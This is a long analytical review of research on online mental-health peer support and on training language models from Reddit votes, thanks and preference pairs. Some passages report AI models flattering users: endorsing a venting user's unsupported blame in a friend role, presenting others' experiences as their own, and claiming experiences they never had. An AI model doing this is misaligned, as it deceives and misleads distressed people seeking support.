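The counsellors wrote 2,445 more labelled sentences than the peers, and the information category accounts for 2,430 of that difference. Across all other categories, the two groups wrote almost the same number of sentences (5,985 by counsellors and 5,970 by peers).

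Because each side has 1,000 conversations, the raw counts show what a seeker could expect to receive in one of them, which was on average about one reflection from a counsellor or 0.8 from a peer. The shares show how supporters divide up their replies, and roughly what mix of sentences a model would see in training. Welivita and Pu recommend increasing the percentage of reflections in peer replies before using them to train a chatbot. The shares don't support this as a way to match the counsellors, because the peers' percentage is already about the same.

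Even counsellors gave only 23% of their advice with permission, as motivational interviewing defines it, compared with 7% for peers. Welivita and Pu call this the counsellors' mistake, but it may have more to do with the website, because a counsellor who has one chance to answer a stranger's question can't easily ask for permission and wait.

The difference in websites could also explain some of the gap in information between counsellors and peers. CounselChat exists partly to connect counsellors with potential clients, which gives them a reason to display their knowledge. People also go to CounselChat with a question, while many people on r/offmychest (one of RED's main sources) just want to say something. A fairer comparison would have both groups answer the same posts.

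In *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums*, Lahnala, Zhao and colleagues (2021) compared comments by mental health professionals and peers on Reddit. They identified 283 professionals from the job titles displayed on r/psychotherapy, a forum for licensed therapists. They then collected threads from 77 support-related subreddits in which one of these professionals had replied directly to the poster. This gave them 9,685 comments by professionals and 92,698 by other members, whom they treated as peers. A simple classifier that counted words could tell the two groups apart 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

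Peers used more words like "I" and "we", more words about the past and more swearing, while professionals used more "you" and "they" and more words about the future. This pattern is consistent with peers talking more about their own lives, so the gap in self-disclosure probably isn't just a difference between websites. The evidence is indirect, though, because people also use "I" without disclosing anything about their lives, as in "I'm so sorry". The gap in information remains untested because these word counts don't show who was explaining something.

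### What a supporter's own story does

The stranger who kept her mother's number in her phone for a year shows the woman with the voicemail that someone else did the same odd thing and, two years on, is well enough to write about it. A general statement of sympathy can't show her that. *Perspectives and Experiences of Stakeholders on Self-Disclosure of Peers in Mental Health* (Adler Ben-Dor, Kraus et al., 2024) describes similar benefits in mental health services that employ people who have been ill. By talking about their own illness and recovery, these workers can build trust, offer hope and become role models. Forum members may do the same, but without the training or supervision that some of these workers get.

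A personal story can also show why advice is worth taking. In *‘In my experience …’*, Lindroos Cermakova, Semino and colleagues (2025) studied 146,388 posts from two British mental health forums. They found 669 uses of "in my experience", "from my experience" and variants such as "from my own experience". In 99% of cases, the writer was giving information or advice, often about treatment or how to get help. This high share is partly due to the choice of phrase, which people tend to use before a general claim. Searching for it would miss experiences described without it, such as "I cried in the car most mornings".

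The researchers also looked at 263 posts in which someone thanked or praised another member for sharing their experience. In 69% of them, the writer shared something personal in return. In 10%, the writer reported feeling better, less alone or more supported, though others may have felt the same without mentioning it. The result shows that one disclosure often leads to another. It doesn't measure how often a supporter's story helps, because the posts come only from people who were appreciative, and some of the writers were probably supporters or moderators thanking a seeker for opening up.

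Therapists have traditionally worried that talking about themselves will shift attention away from the patient. Welivita and Pu distinguish between disclosures about the counselling itself, such as how the counsellor feels about something the client has said, and disclosures about the counsellor's life outside it. They consider the first kind more useful in most cases, and found more of it on CounselChat. Peers on Reddit mostly wrote about their own lives. One compared a seeker to a childhood friend and added, "Being her friend was exhausting."

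That remark is about the supporter's feelings and gives the seeker a reason to feel like a burden. A kinder story can cause a similar problem if it goes on too long. Suppose the stranger with the phone number had gone on to describe her mother's diagnosis, the argument with her sister about the funeral and how badly she still sleeps. The woman might have felt that she had to comfort the stranger. The original story is short and stays close to the voicemail, so it is still about the woman's situation even though every sentence describes someone else's life.

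Supporters who have been through something similar may still miss what is different about the seeker's case. In laboratory experiments, people with a similar experience tended to feel more concern, but were no better at judging what the other person felt, and in some experiments were worse. *Moderate similarity leads to empathic concern* adds that a very close similarity can cause personal distress, which turns people's attention to themselves. For example, a man whose father died recently might start by answering a woman who has also lost her father and end up writing about his own.

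People who provide peer support professionally have to learn how much to share about their own experiences. In interviews for *Peer-supported Open Dialogue*, one peer practitioner described self-disclosure as a "balancing act" and another admitted to "splurting it out" at first. They had colleagues and could watch how the other person reacted, whereas a forum member usually posts the whole story at once and may never hear back.

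Lahnala and colleagues found that "I" was more common in comments the seeker didn't answer, and "you" in those the seeker did. This could mean that seekers lose interest when supporters talk about themselves. But comments with "you" are also more likely to contain a question, and a seeker can find a supporter's story comforting without having anything to say in return.

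## Thanks and votes as signs that a reply helped

Forums already record how people react to replies. Seekers write "thank you", click "like", add a note to their original post or carry on the conversation, and other readers vote. Researchers get these signals free and in large numbers. Some of them come from the seeker, whose feelings annotators can only guess at. Asking seekers directly how a reply made them feel is slow, and on a forum like r/SuicideWatch it could do harm.

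People also send all of these signals for reasons that have little to do with whether a reply helped. Suppose the woman with the voicemail writes "Thank you so much" to the stranger who told her to stay strong. She may be relieved, or just polite. She might answer the remark about work with "I hadn't thought of it like that. I think I've been hiding there." She has taken in more from this reply, but she hasn't thanked anyone. A reply might also prompt her to ring her sister, which the forum wouldn't record.

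Upvotes come mostly from readers other than the seeker, and high-scoring comments attract more of them because Reddit shows those comments first. The seeker may edit her post to add something like "thank you all, I'm reading every one of these", but those thanks apply to every reply, including any she disliked.

Further replies show that the seeker is still talking. Sharma, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement Patterns of Peer-to-Peer Interactions on Mental Health Platforms*, found that back-and-forth conversations on TalkLife were associated with people staying on the site longer. Staying longer is good for the site, but not necessarily for the seeker. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Digital Support Effective?*, cite research by Massimi and colleagues in which some people stopped using such platforms because their lives had improved.

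### Which condolences get thanked

To study which condolences people found helpful, Zhou and Jurgens searched seekers' replies for a fixed set of grateful phrases. They found these phrases in replies to 23,301 condolences but not in replies to the other 149,992, so about 13% of condolences drew recognisable thanks. They then fitted another logistic regression for whether a condolence received thanks, again allowing for differences between subreddits.

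| Feature of the condolence | Coefficient | Odds of thanks multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: advice | −1.21 | 0.30 |
| Topic: religion | −1.00 | 0.37 |
| Topic: sympathy | −0.91 | 0.40 |
| Topic: personal experience | −0.55 | 0.58 |
| Appraisal-based empathy | −0.17 | 0.84 |
| Minimising phrase ("could be worse") | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| Compassion-like empathy | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.25 | 1.28 |
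| Words shared with the seeker's comment | 0.37 | 1.45 |

A text's topic shares add up to 100%, so the model leaves out one topic and compares the others with it. The topic missing from the published results has "rip", "rest", "peace", "crying" and "onions" (a joking way to admit to tears) among its typical words. The 0.30 for advice therefore apparently compares a condolence that is all advice with one made up entirely of such remarks. Compared with a condolence that is all sympathy, one that is all advice has about three quarters of the odds of thanks. One that is all personal experience has higher odds than either.

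The only topic with a clearly positive coefficient (0.49) is about films and songs. Zhou and Jurgens drew their data from all over Reddit, and some of the gratitude probably came from people discussing a sad scene.

Several results match earlier research on bereaved people, who tend to dislike advice, stock religious phrases and attempts to play down their loss. Two results differ from that research. It found that people disliked forced cheerfulness, but positive condolences on Reddit received more thanks. It also found that people valued empathy, but Reddit condolences that shared the seeker's view of the situation received fewer thanks.

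The effect of appraisal-based empathy is small. If the model used the score on its original scale from 1 to 5, one extra point would lower a condolence's chance of thanks from about 13.4% to 11.6%. The result also provides little evidence about deep empathy, because the human ratings behind this score were mostly close to 1. When the researchers compared scores of 2 or more with lower ones, the coefficient was still negative.

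The regression also held constant the reply's length, its use of the seeker's own words and how often it said "you", all of which went with more thanks. A supporter who understands a seeker is likely to do more of all three, and the −0.17 is only the association between empathy and thanks that remains after accounting for them. Understanding replies may therefore have drawn as many thanks overall as other replies, or more.

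### Whether people turned to Reddit for something lighter

Zhou and Jurgens suggest that people may come to Reddit for lighter, less personal support, which would explain why positive remarks did well. They also suggest that seekers may want information more than empathy, but advice did badly in their own results, which counts against this. Condolences also did badly on medical topics (−1.42) and on legal and financial ones (−0.97).

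Their last explanation is that the list of phrases missed some gratitude. They first argue that missed thanks would only make the estimated effects look smaller, which is true if the list misses thanks equally often for every kind of reply. But a perceptive reply may be more likely to draw an answer like "I think I've been hiding there", which no list of thank-you phrases would catch. If seekers were equally grateful for both kinds of reply, missing about one more grateful answer in seven after the more empathetic kind would be enough to produce the whole difference between 13.4% and 11.6%. Since the effect is so small, missed gratitude seems the most plausible explanation.

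### Likes and replies on TalkLife

Sharma and colleagues found a more encouraging result for empathy on TalkLife, where they could see whether the seeker had liked a reply. Replies with strong empathy received 45% more likes from seekers than replies with none. The pattern held for emotional reactions and interpretations but not for explorations, which are mostly questions. Strong explorations received 44% fewer likes and 47% more replies.

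Replies that ask about seekers' feelings get fewer likes but more responses from seekers, so the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether seekers welcome such questions. This is probably because a like can politely end an exchange, but a question calls for an answer. If someone asks the woman what her father says in the voicemail, a like would be an odd response.

Seekers were also 79% more likely to follow a supporter within 24 hours of a reply that showed any empathy than after one that showed none. This is a weak test because "Everything will be fine" is enough to count as empathy, and the replies with none include insults as well as plain advice.

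The TalkLife and Reddit results conflict less than they seem to. Emotional reactions resemble the compassion-like score, which also went with more thanks on Reddit. Interpretations include stories about similar experiences, which drew more thanks on Reddit than sympathy or advice did. The studies disagree about replies that show an understanding of how the seeker sees things, but the TalkLife study counted likes from people with mental health problems, while the Reddit study counted written thanks from anyone who sounded distressed. The TalkLife figures are also simple comparisons, so longer replies might explain some of the extra likes. Scoring the same replies with both classifiers, and comparing the scores with both likes and thanks, would show which of these differences matters.

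### Combining the signals in RedditESS

If every signal is flawed in its own way, combining several might cancel out some of the flaws. Alghamdi, Kumarage and colleagues (2025), in *REDDITESS*, tried this with comments from Reddit forums on anxiety, depression, stress, post-traumatic stress and general mental health. Their dataset, RedditESS, gives each comment three automatic labels:

| Source of the label | A comment counts as effective if | Effective | Not effective |
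|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The seeker's edit, or a comment on their own post, welcomes the support | 5,102 | 3,401 |
| Votes | Someone besides its writer upvoted it, and it isn't controversial | 7,147 | 1,356 |
| Reply | The seeker's reply contains thanks and sounds strongly positive | 3,927 | 4,576 |

A comment is classified as "effective" overall if at least two of its labels are positive, although downvotes or controversy can disqualify it. Of the 8,503 comments, 5,718 were classified as effective and 2,785 as not effective. Downvotes and controversy apparently disqualified only 14 comments, since 5,732 had two or more positive labels.

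The edit label applies to a whole post, so every comment under it gets the same label. Suppose the woman adds "Edit: thank you everyone" to her post and answers each stranger. "Stay strong" and the reply about work then each need only one upvote from a passer-by to count as effective. Suppose instead that she edits the post to fix a typo. Alghamdi and colleagues treat an edit that doesn't mention support as a sign that she didn't get enough, so each comment now needs both an upvote and a warm thank-you from her. An upvoted "Stay strong" would count as effective if she answered "Thank you so much!", but an upvoted reply about work would not if she answered that she had been hiding there.

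Of the 3,927 comments with a thankful, positive reply, 2,464 had all three positive labels, so at most 1,463 had exactly two. But 3,268 comments had exactly two positive labels, so at least 1,805 of them, nearly a third of all the "effective" comments, must have passed on the edit and votes alone. For these, the seeker's direct reply didn't meet the dataset's own test of gratitude.

RedditESS also includes only posts that the seeker edited. Alghamdi and colleagues reason that someone who edits a post is reflecting on it and on the attention it received. But this favours people who came back, and edits that acknowledged support came almost 11 days after the post on average. The dataset leaves out people who felt worse and left, or felt better and forgot about the thread. Edits can also change or remove what the supporters were responding to.

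The labels also cover only comments that the seeker answered, about 14% of those the team had collected from edited posts. A reply that upset a seeker so much that she stopped writing could therefore never appear as a "not effective" example.

The test of gratitude may even penalise engagement. Seekers wrote about 30 words on average in reply to "effective" comments and about 50 in reply to the others. (According to the paper's text, replies to supportive comments were longer, but its table shows the reverse for all five forums.) A short "thank you, this means a lot" easily passes a test for positive wording, while a long reply that begins with thanks and then describes a terrible week may fail.

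### What the experts thought of the labels

Three experts reviewed 564 of the comments, four from each of 141 posts. They agreed with 94.68% of the "effective" labels but only 27.30% of the "not effective" ones. They considered the rest of the comments labeled "not effective" supportive.

Those percentages fit a sample of 282 comments labelled effective and 282 labelled ineffective, in which the experts agreed with 267 of the effective labels and 77 of the ineffective ones. If that was the sample, they agreed with 61% of the labels overall and considered 84% of the comments supportive. Labelling every comment effective would therefore have matched their judgments much more often than RedditESS did. Correcting the agreement between the labels and the experts for chance gives a kappa of about 0.22.

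Alghamdi and colleagues explain that their method is deliberately strict and underestimates support to avoid false positives. Requiring strong evidence before calling a comment effective is reasonable, but the label "not effective" then means only "not shown to be effective". However, the method isn't strict about comments under a post whose author thanked everyone.

The labels did better at identifying the best comments. When the experts ranked the four comments under each post, they mostly placed the "effective" ones first or second and the others third or fourth. Comments under the same post share an edit label, so any difference in their overall labels must come from votes and direct replies. This is some evidence that those two signals are useful for comparing replies to the same person. But the experts' instructions defined support partly by community validation, so their rankings weren't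 a fully independent test of these signals.

### When people approve of the wrong thing

The experts also noticed that some replies joined in with a seeker's negative venting, which they called a "pity party". These replies were labeled effective because they said what the seeker wanted to hear.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in replies written by a language model. They distinguished three things a supportive reply can do. Suppose a man writes that his brother missed their mother's funeral because he never cared about her. "Of course you're hurt" *soothes* him. "Could he have been unable to face it?" *reframes* the event. "He obviously never cared" *endorses* the man's explanation, although the reply's writer knows nothing about the brother.

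The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer almost 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: without a role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the answers. Both roles made the answers more soothing, but GPT-5.6 endorsed more and reframed less as a friend, and did the reverse as a therapist.

The team then asked 94 adults in the United States to rate some of the answers for helpfulness. The friend scored 2.87 out of 4 and the therapist 2.78. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than half a point would be too small to matter. The raters also missed much of the endorsement, even though the questionnaire asked about it directly. Two clinically trained annotators had agreed on 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of them.

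With so few instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The trained annotators also didn't agree very well about endorsement (kappa 0.40). The raters were reading answers to other people's troubles. The man with the brother might have rated the friend much higher than they did, which would make approval an even worse guide.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement isn't always bad. Someone whose partner hits them may need to hear that the partner is in the wrong. But their distinction shows a problem with appraisal-based measures of empathy, which give supporters higher scores for judging the situation as the seeker does, including who is responsible for it. "He obviously never cared" could score well. A supporter can understand the man's view of his brother without sharing it, and neither a thank-you nor an empathy score based on shared judgments would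 reliably distinguish understanding from agreement.

### Following seekers over time

Chi and colleagues didn't measure what happened to people after they read an answer. Saha and Sharma (2020), in *Causal Factors of Effective Psychosocial Outcomes in Online Mental Health Communities*, tried to measure this for 38,977 TalkLife users. They used each person's first three posts as a baseline, examined the replies to the next eight, and looked for change in everything the person posted afterwards. They then grouped people who had started out alike and compared the 6,789 who improved most with 16,972 from the bottom half.

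The style, content and length of replies made a significant difference, but their number and speed did not. People who improved had received replies that matched their writing style and subject more closely, varied more and were slightly longer (20 words on average, compared with 18). These replies also contained more emotional support and information.

The result for matching fits the gratitude regression, in which shared wording was associated with more thanks. The result for speed does not fit, because on Reddit a ten-hour delay roughly halved the odds of thanks, perhaps because the seeker had stopped reading. But first replies on TalkLife took only about six minutes on average, so Saha and Sharma could hardly have detected the effect of a long wait.

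Their measure of improvement is debatable. It combines signs of distress in a person's language with features such as how often they post and how much they reply to others, and counts more activity as better. But *Secondhand Stress* (2026) found that on two forums for applicants to graduate and business schools, people who engaged with stressful posts went on to write more comments, and their language also showed more anxiety, depression and stress. Saha and Sharma also had to leave out anyone who stopped using TalkLife. The same problem affects Park and Conway's finding, cited in *Bursts of Activity* (2020), that people's language on Reddit became more positive the longer they used a community, since those who found it useless may have left.

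Fewer people drop out of a study if it looks for change within a single conversation. Wadden, August and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations*, did this with 7,000 group discussions. Participants' psychological perspective improved during the discussions, and more so when a moderator was present. But this method can't show whether the improvement lasted until the next day.

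Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring benefit directly. They studied a platform where volunteers with about an hour's training chat privately by text with seekers, who can also fill in short questionnaires about depression and anxiety. More than 74,000 people had completed the depression questionnaire at least twice. The researchers matched people who had chatted between two questionnaires with similar people who hadn't, and found that chatting was associated with slightly greater improvement. They estimated the average benefit of a chat at 1.6% for depression and 0.6% for anxiety, with a larger benefit for people who had started out worse.

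Seekers tended to have better depression scores when volunteers reflected back what the seeker had said, and better outcomes when volunteers stressed the seeker's freedom to choose. Symptoms tended to be worse when volunteers tried to persuade or gave information. Giving information therefore looks harmful in this study but helpful in Saha and Sharma's, and advice, which is closely related, drew few thanks on Reddit.

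The data from Yang and colleagues can't establish their claim that giving information makes symptoms worse. Volunteers may send more links and explanations to people who are already getting worse, and the program that detected information was not very accurate (F1 score 0.574). A randomised trial could settle the question, but the researchers ruled one out on ethical grounds. A platform with repeated questionnaires could still check whether the people who thank their supporters are the ones whose symptoms improve.

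## Training models on replies and votes

Votes and thanks are uncertain evidence that a reply helped, but three projects have already trained models on them, each using supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). *LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) used votes from r/SuicideWatch. *Aligning with Lived Experience*, which presents the COPES dataset, used a language model to merge several comments into one reply. Alghamdi and colleagues used RedditESS, their collection of comments automatically labelled for effectiveness.

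### What a pair and a vote contribute

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole reply. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, averaged over all the post-reply pairs:

loss = −log π(y | x)

Here x is the post, y is the reply someone wrote to it, and π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that reply, given the post. If the model assigns "Stay strong" a probability of 1%, the loss for that pair is 4.6, and at 10% it is 2.3.

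If the training data contained only the thread of the woman with the voicemail, the average loss over the three replies she received would be lowest when the model assigned each a probability of one third. With thousands of threads, the model learns roughly how common each kind of reply is after each kind of post. The loss formula doesn't include votes, so researchers can use them only to choose which post-reply pairs to train on.

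Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a loss that compares two replies to the same post:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

The preferred reply is y₁ and the rejected one is y₂. π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become. β is 0.05 or 0.1 in these experiments, and higher values keep the model closer to the frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

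The two models are identical at the start, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose the preferred reply is the one about work and the rejected one is "Stay strong". If training doubles the probability of the first and halves the probability of the second, the logarithms differ by log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

Training uses votes only to determine which of two comments ranks higher, so a comment that won by 16 votes counts the same as one that won by 500. The higher-scoring comment may also have won because it was posted first and had longer to collect votes. For this reason, *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), which used comment scores to infer the unwritten norms of health communities, compared comments posted at about the same time. LLUMI's selection rules require a large gap in score but don't limit how far apart the comments were posted.

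Another weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. If training halves the probability of the preferred reply but cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth, the loss still falls. Kim and colleagues therefore added the fine-tuning loss for the preferred reply. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this helps keep the preferred text likely in absolute terms.

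Neither formula specifies who writes the replies. In these projects, many of them came from other language models:

| | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| LLUMI, first round | High-scoring comment | Low-scoring comment, or a reply by the model itself |
| LLUMI, second round | Whichever of a comment, a GPT-5-nano reply and a LLUMI reply crowdworkers rated higher | The lower-rated one |
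| COPES | GPT-4.1's merger of several comments | Deliberately bad reply by GPT-4.1 |
| RedditESS | Comment with a high combined score | Comment with a low combined score |

### LLUMI and the votes of r/SuicideWatch

Kim and colleagues want to help peer supporters write replies, not replace them. They chose Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters that was already trained to follow instructions. It is small enough for a community to run on its own computers, without sending posts to an outside company.

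The researchers fine-tuned their model on 42,503 examples drawn from more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments. They used the top three comments on each post, provided that these had a score of at least 2. For DPO, they paired comments from the top 2% by score with comments from the bottom 15% in the same thread, requiring a difference of at least 15 points. Quiet threads rarely contain such a pair, so the preferences come mostly from busy ones. The researchers also paired top human comments with replies by their own fine-tuned model and always treated the human comment as better, although nobody had voted on the model's replies. In total, there were 4,390 pairs of both kinds.

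To evaluate the result, they recruited participants through Prolific, a site for paid research volunteers. A total of 210 people took part over two rounds. They rated replies to other people's posts from 1 to 5, and no seeker rated a reply to their own post. These are the averages from the first round:

| | Original comments | GPT-5-nano | LLUMI after training on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |
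| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Connection | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Practical guidance | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

LLUMI's lead in empathy over GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, is not statistically significant. Its lead over the comments is very large, which is odd for a model that learned from comments. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO shouldn't be expected to produce replies much better than the preferred ones in its training data.

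### Why LLUMI outscored the comments

Part of the answer may be that LLUMI was trained on popular comments, while the raters may have read more ordinary ones. The choice of comments matters, because their average empathy rating was only about 2.14 in the second round, which used different posts. (Kim and colleagues report that the later model's 4.41 was 106% higher.) But the study gives no separate ratings for the comments used as preferred replies, so it is unclear whether they would have come close to 4.36.

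Length seems a weaker explanation. In a separate analysis of wording, the original comments averaged 215 words, GPT-5-nano's replies 155 and LLUMI's 239. If the rated replies were of similar length, GPT-5-nano's scored higher than the comments despite being shorter. However, a few very long comments could have raised the 215-word average, and in another part of the study the original comments averaged only 33 words. Raters could reasonably give a one-line comment a low score for practical guidance.

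The most likely explanation is that Mistral could already write replies that these raters liked. GPT-5-nano scored about as well without LLUMI's training, so a model doesn't need that training to do well with them. LLUMI's fine-tuning was also light, with one pass through the examples at a learning rate (the setting that scales each adjustment) one twentieth of what the team used for another model in the same study. LLUMI's prompt included an instruction to respond with "warmth, validation, and concise support", which the people on r/SuicideWatch never had.

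The evaluation didn't include replies from the original Mistral model given the same prompt, so the ratings can't show that training on votes improved the model at all.

The style of the replies also suggests that much of it came from Mistral. On an automatic scale of formality from 0 to 1, the comments averaged 0.53 and LLUMI's replies 0.98. The comments were more personal and narrative, while LLUMI's language was more analytical. LLUMI also repeated words more (0.61, compared with 0.43 for the comments). Longer texts tend to repeat more words, but LLUMI's replies were only 11% longer on average.

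This happened even though some of the preference pairs trained the model to favour human replies over its own. The original Mistral model may have been even more formal, but LLUMI's style was still far from the forum's.

### Ratings in place of votes

Kim and colleagues then turned the first round of ratings into 675 more preference pairs. For each post, they compared the original comment, GPT-5-nano's reply and LLUMI's reply in pairs, and preferred whichever had the higher average rating. Across the five questions, the original comments averaged 2.9 and both models' replies averaged about 4.3, so the comment must usually have been the rejected reply in pairs that included one.

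The first round of DPO trained LLUMI to prefer popular comments to its own replies. The second round worked against this, because it mostly trained LLUMI to prefer its own replies, or GPT-5-nano's, to comments.

The new version wrote longer replies, averaging 331 words, and its repetition score rose to 0.70. Its lead over GPT-5-nano in empathy did not grow (0.09 before, 0.07 after). The clearest gain was in practical guidance, where GPT-5-nano's lead had been largest. That lead shrank from 0.35 to 0.08. Kim and colleagues see the improvement as a sign that votes work best when combined with direct human ratings. They may be right, but some of the gain could come from imitating GPT-5-nano's advice.

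LLUMI also did fairly well on CounselBench, a set of counselling questions, when GPT-4.1 graded its answers. It scored 4.83 out of 5 for empathy but only 4.26 for specificity, while a Llama model ten times its size scored 5.00. LLUMI gave unrequested medical advice more often than the three other models, at a rate of 0.10 versus 0.01 to 0.05. Forum members often give advice without being asked, so this could come from the Reddit data, but it could equally be a weakness of a small model.

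The project includes a second model, which revises a supporter's draft. Its training examples paired real forum comments with improved versions written by GPT-5-nano, which the model learned to reproduce.

Participants preferred this model's revision to the original comment in 173 of 211 cases. The tool is supposed to keep the supporter's voice, but average agreement that it preserved the original was 2.89 out of 5 for content and 2.67 for style, both below the midpoint. The researchers also instructed GPT-5-nano not to mention hotlines or other crisis resources, although the posts came from a forum for suicidal people. That instruction doesn't show what the community prefers.

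### COPES and merged advice

GPT-4.1 wrote the training replies in COPES by merging the comments on each post into one reply, usually of 200 to 300 words. Every suggestion had to come from a comment, and the reply could not reveal that it was a summary. GPT-4.1 was also told to present commenters' experience as its own knowledge, with phrases such as "I've found that". For example, a commenter's account of keeping her mother's phone number for a year might become a remark that many people keep a number they will never call again.

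GPT-4.1 also wrote the rejected replies, which had to offer at least three useless suggestions in a harmful style, such as moralising or playing down the problem. The advice in the preferred replies therefore came from the forum, but most of the wording came from GPT-4.1 and its instructions.

The team trained three small models on 3,118 of the posts and tested them on 668 others. Their main measure, *strategy alignment*, is the share of a model's suggestions that resemble those in the merged replies. Another language model splits each reply into individual suggestions. A program then finds up to ten similar posts from the same group of subreddits and checks whether each suggestion is close in meaning to any suggestion in the merged replies to those posts.

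| | Before training | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi (medical) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The gains for Qwen and Gemma are large and statistically significant. Both models learned which kinds of advice the merged replies tend to contain and could apply this to new posts.

MediPhi, a Microsoft model trained on medical text, scored 0.46 before any training on COPES data, almost as high as the other models scored after training. Much of the matching advice, such as seeing a therapist or talking to a friend, must therefore be common outside these forums, which makes it harder to say that the other models learned from lived experience. The score is a share, so a model can also raise it by making fewer and more ordinary suggestions.

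The measure also excludes anything that isn't advice. "Work is just the one place that isn't quiet" contains no suggestion, so it would not affect a model's score. *Aligning with Lived Experience* acknowledges that the method can miss support that works through personal stories or emotional validation.

### Why DPO added so little

Pan and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the last column of the table. They trained a general-purpose model on preference pairs of varying quality and tested it on a benchmark of everyday requests. When they always used the worst replies as the rejected ones and improved the preferred ones, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5. When they always used the best replies as the preferred ones and varied the rejected ones, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5.

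In COPES, the models had already learned from the preferred replies during fine-tuning, so DPO added only the contrast with the bad ones. That contrast is easy to learn, because a model can reduce the loss by making insults and lectures less likely, without learning which sound advice suits which post. Modern chat models seldom insult a grieving person anyway, and strategy alignment wouldn't measure an improvement in politeness.

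LLUMI's low-scoring comments may offer a more useful contrast because real people wrote them in reply to the same post. But a low score is less reliable evidence of bad support, which is why the COPES team gave up on using downvoted comments.

DPO also seems to have made the replies less specific. After fine-tuning alone, Gemma's replies were mostly as close in topic to the merged replies as they had been before training. After DPO, all three models' replies were less close in topic to the merged replies than before training. The largest drop in similarity was 32.5%, for Gemma on posts from forums about trauma and abuse. The replies had moved towards broad themes of support.

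### A shift towards practical advice

Before training, Qwen and Gemma mostly suggested ways to soothe oneself or see the situation differently. Training moved their advice towards practical steps, such as seeking treatment or setting boundaries. But for posts about trauma and abuse, self-soothing remained the most common kind of advice from all three models. Its share rose for Qwen and MediPhi but fell by about 21% for Gemma.

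GPT-4.1 was instructed to prioritise "good and actionable ideas" from the comments, so a comment that only kept the seeker company would have contributed little to the merged reply. Some of the shift may therefore come from the instructions rather than from Reddit's supporters being more practical than language models. The researchers could measure how much by extracting the advice from the original comments and comparing its mix with that in the merged replies.

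The evidence on tone is weaker. The team counted words in eight emotional and tonal categories and measured how far each model's mix was from the mix in the merged replies. Fine-tuning brought Gemma significantly closer (the distance fell from 3.23 to 2.79), but the changes for Qwen and MediPhi were small and not significant. The merged replies were also GPT-4.1's imitation of a Reddit user, so their tone may differ from that of real users.

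All the main results come from automatic scoring. The researchers themselves checked samples of the labels and of the extracted suggestions, but no seeker, forum member or outside rater judged the models' replies. The paper warns that a better score on COPES is not evidence that a model is a safe or effective source of support.

### RedditESS and the comparison with an untrained model

Alghamdi and colleagues trained Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on a random sample of about 33,000 comments. Most of these had no effectiveness label because the seeker hadn't answered them, so the researchers ranked the comments by adding up three scores between 0 and 1:

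- the probability that a comment is effective, according to a classifier trained on the RedditESS labels
- how positive its wording is, according to another model
- how its likes rank among the comments on the same post

Comments that were controversial or had more downvotes than upvotes received a negative total. The highest-ranking comments served as preferred replies and the lowest as rejected ones.

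People wrote both replies in each RedditESS pair, so the dataset stays closer to the forum than COPES does. But models supplied two of the three scores. The classifier was right about 76% of the time, compared with about 67% for calling every comment effective. Positive wording also counts as much as the community's likes. If "Stay strong" scored 0.7 from the classifier, 0.9 for positive wording and 0.5 for likes, its total of 2.1 would beat the 1.9 for the reply about work, with scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, even though readers liked the reply about work much more.

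In 71.6% of blind comparisons, annotators preferred the trained model's reply to the original Llama 2's. This matches 101 wins on 141 posts, and the annotators judged 141 posts elsewhere in the study. If the comparison used those posts, the true rate is probably between 64% and 79%.

This is the only one of the three projects in which people compared the trained model with the original, so it is the best evidence that training on forum comments can change replies in a way that readers notice and like. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning or DPO caused the improvement, or what about the replies improved. Annotators had complained that the original model rambled and used emoji in serious situations. The labelled comments averaged 76 words, so a model that learned only to be brief and leave out emoji might have won many of the comparisons.

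The annotators didn't compare the trained model with human comments. They had made that comparison for three untrained models, Llama 2, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemma, on the 141 posts. They preferred the human comments on 49 posts and the models' replies on 21, rated them equal on 34, and disagreed on the other 37.

LLUMI's raters, by contrast, scored machine replies far above comments. The newer GPT-5-nano may write better replies, but the studies also used different forums, comments and judges. RedditESS's annotators, who were subject experts, objected to some machine replies that claimed experiences the model couldn't have had. Llama 2 described itself as a "first responder" before it was trained on this dataset, so forum data isn't the only source of such claims.

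### What carried over from the forum

The evidence is strongest for the content of advice. Qwen and Gemma learned to make suggestions more like those in the merged replies, and every suggestion in those replies was supposed to come from a comment. But about half of the models' suggestions matched nothing in the merged replies to similar posts. The measure also can't show whether a matching suggestion suited the person receiving it.

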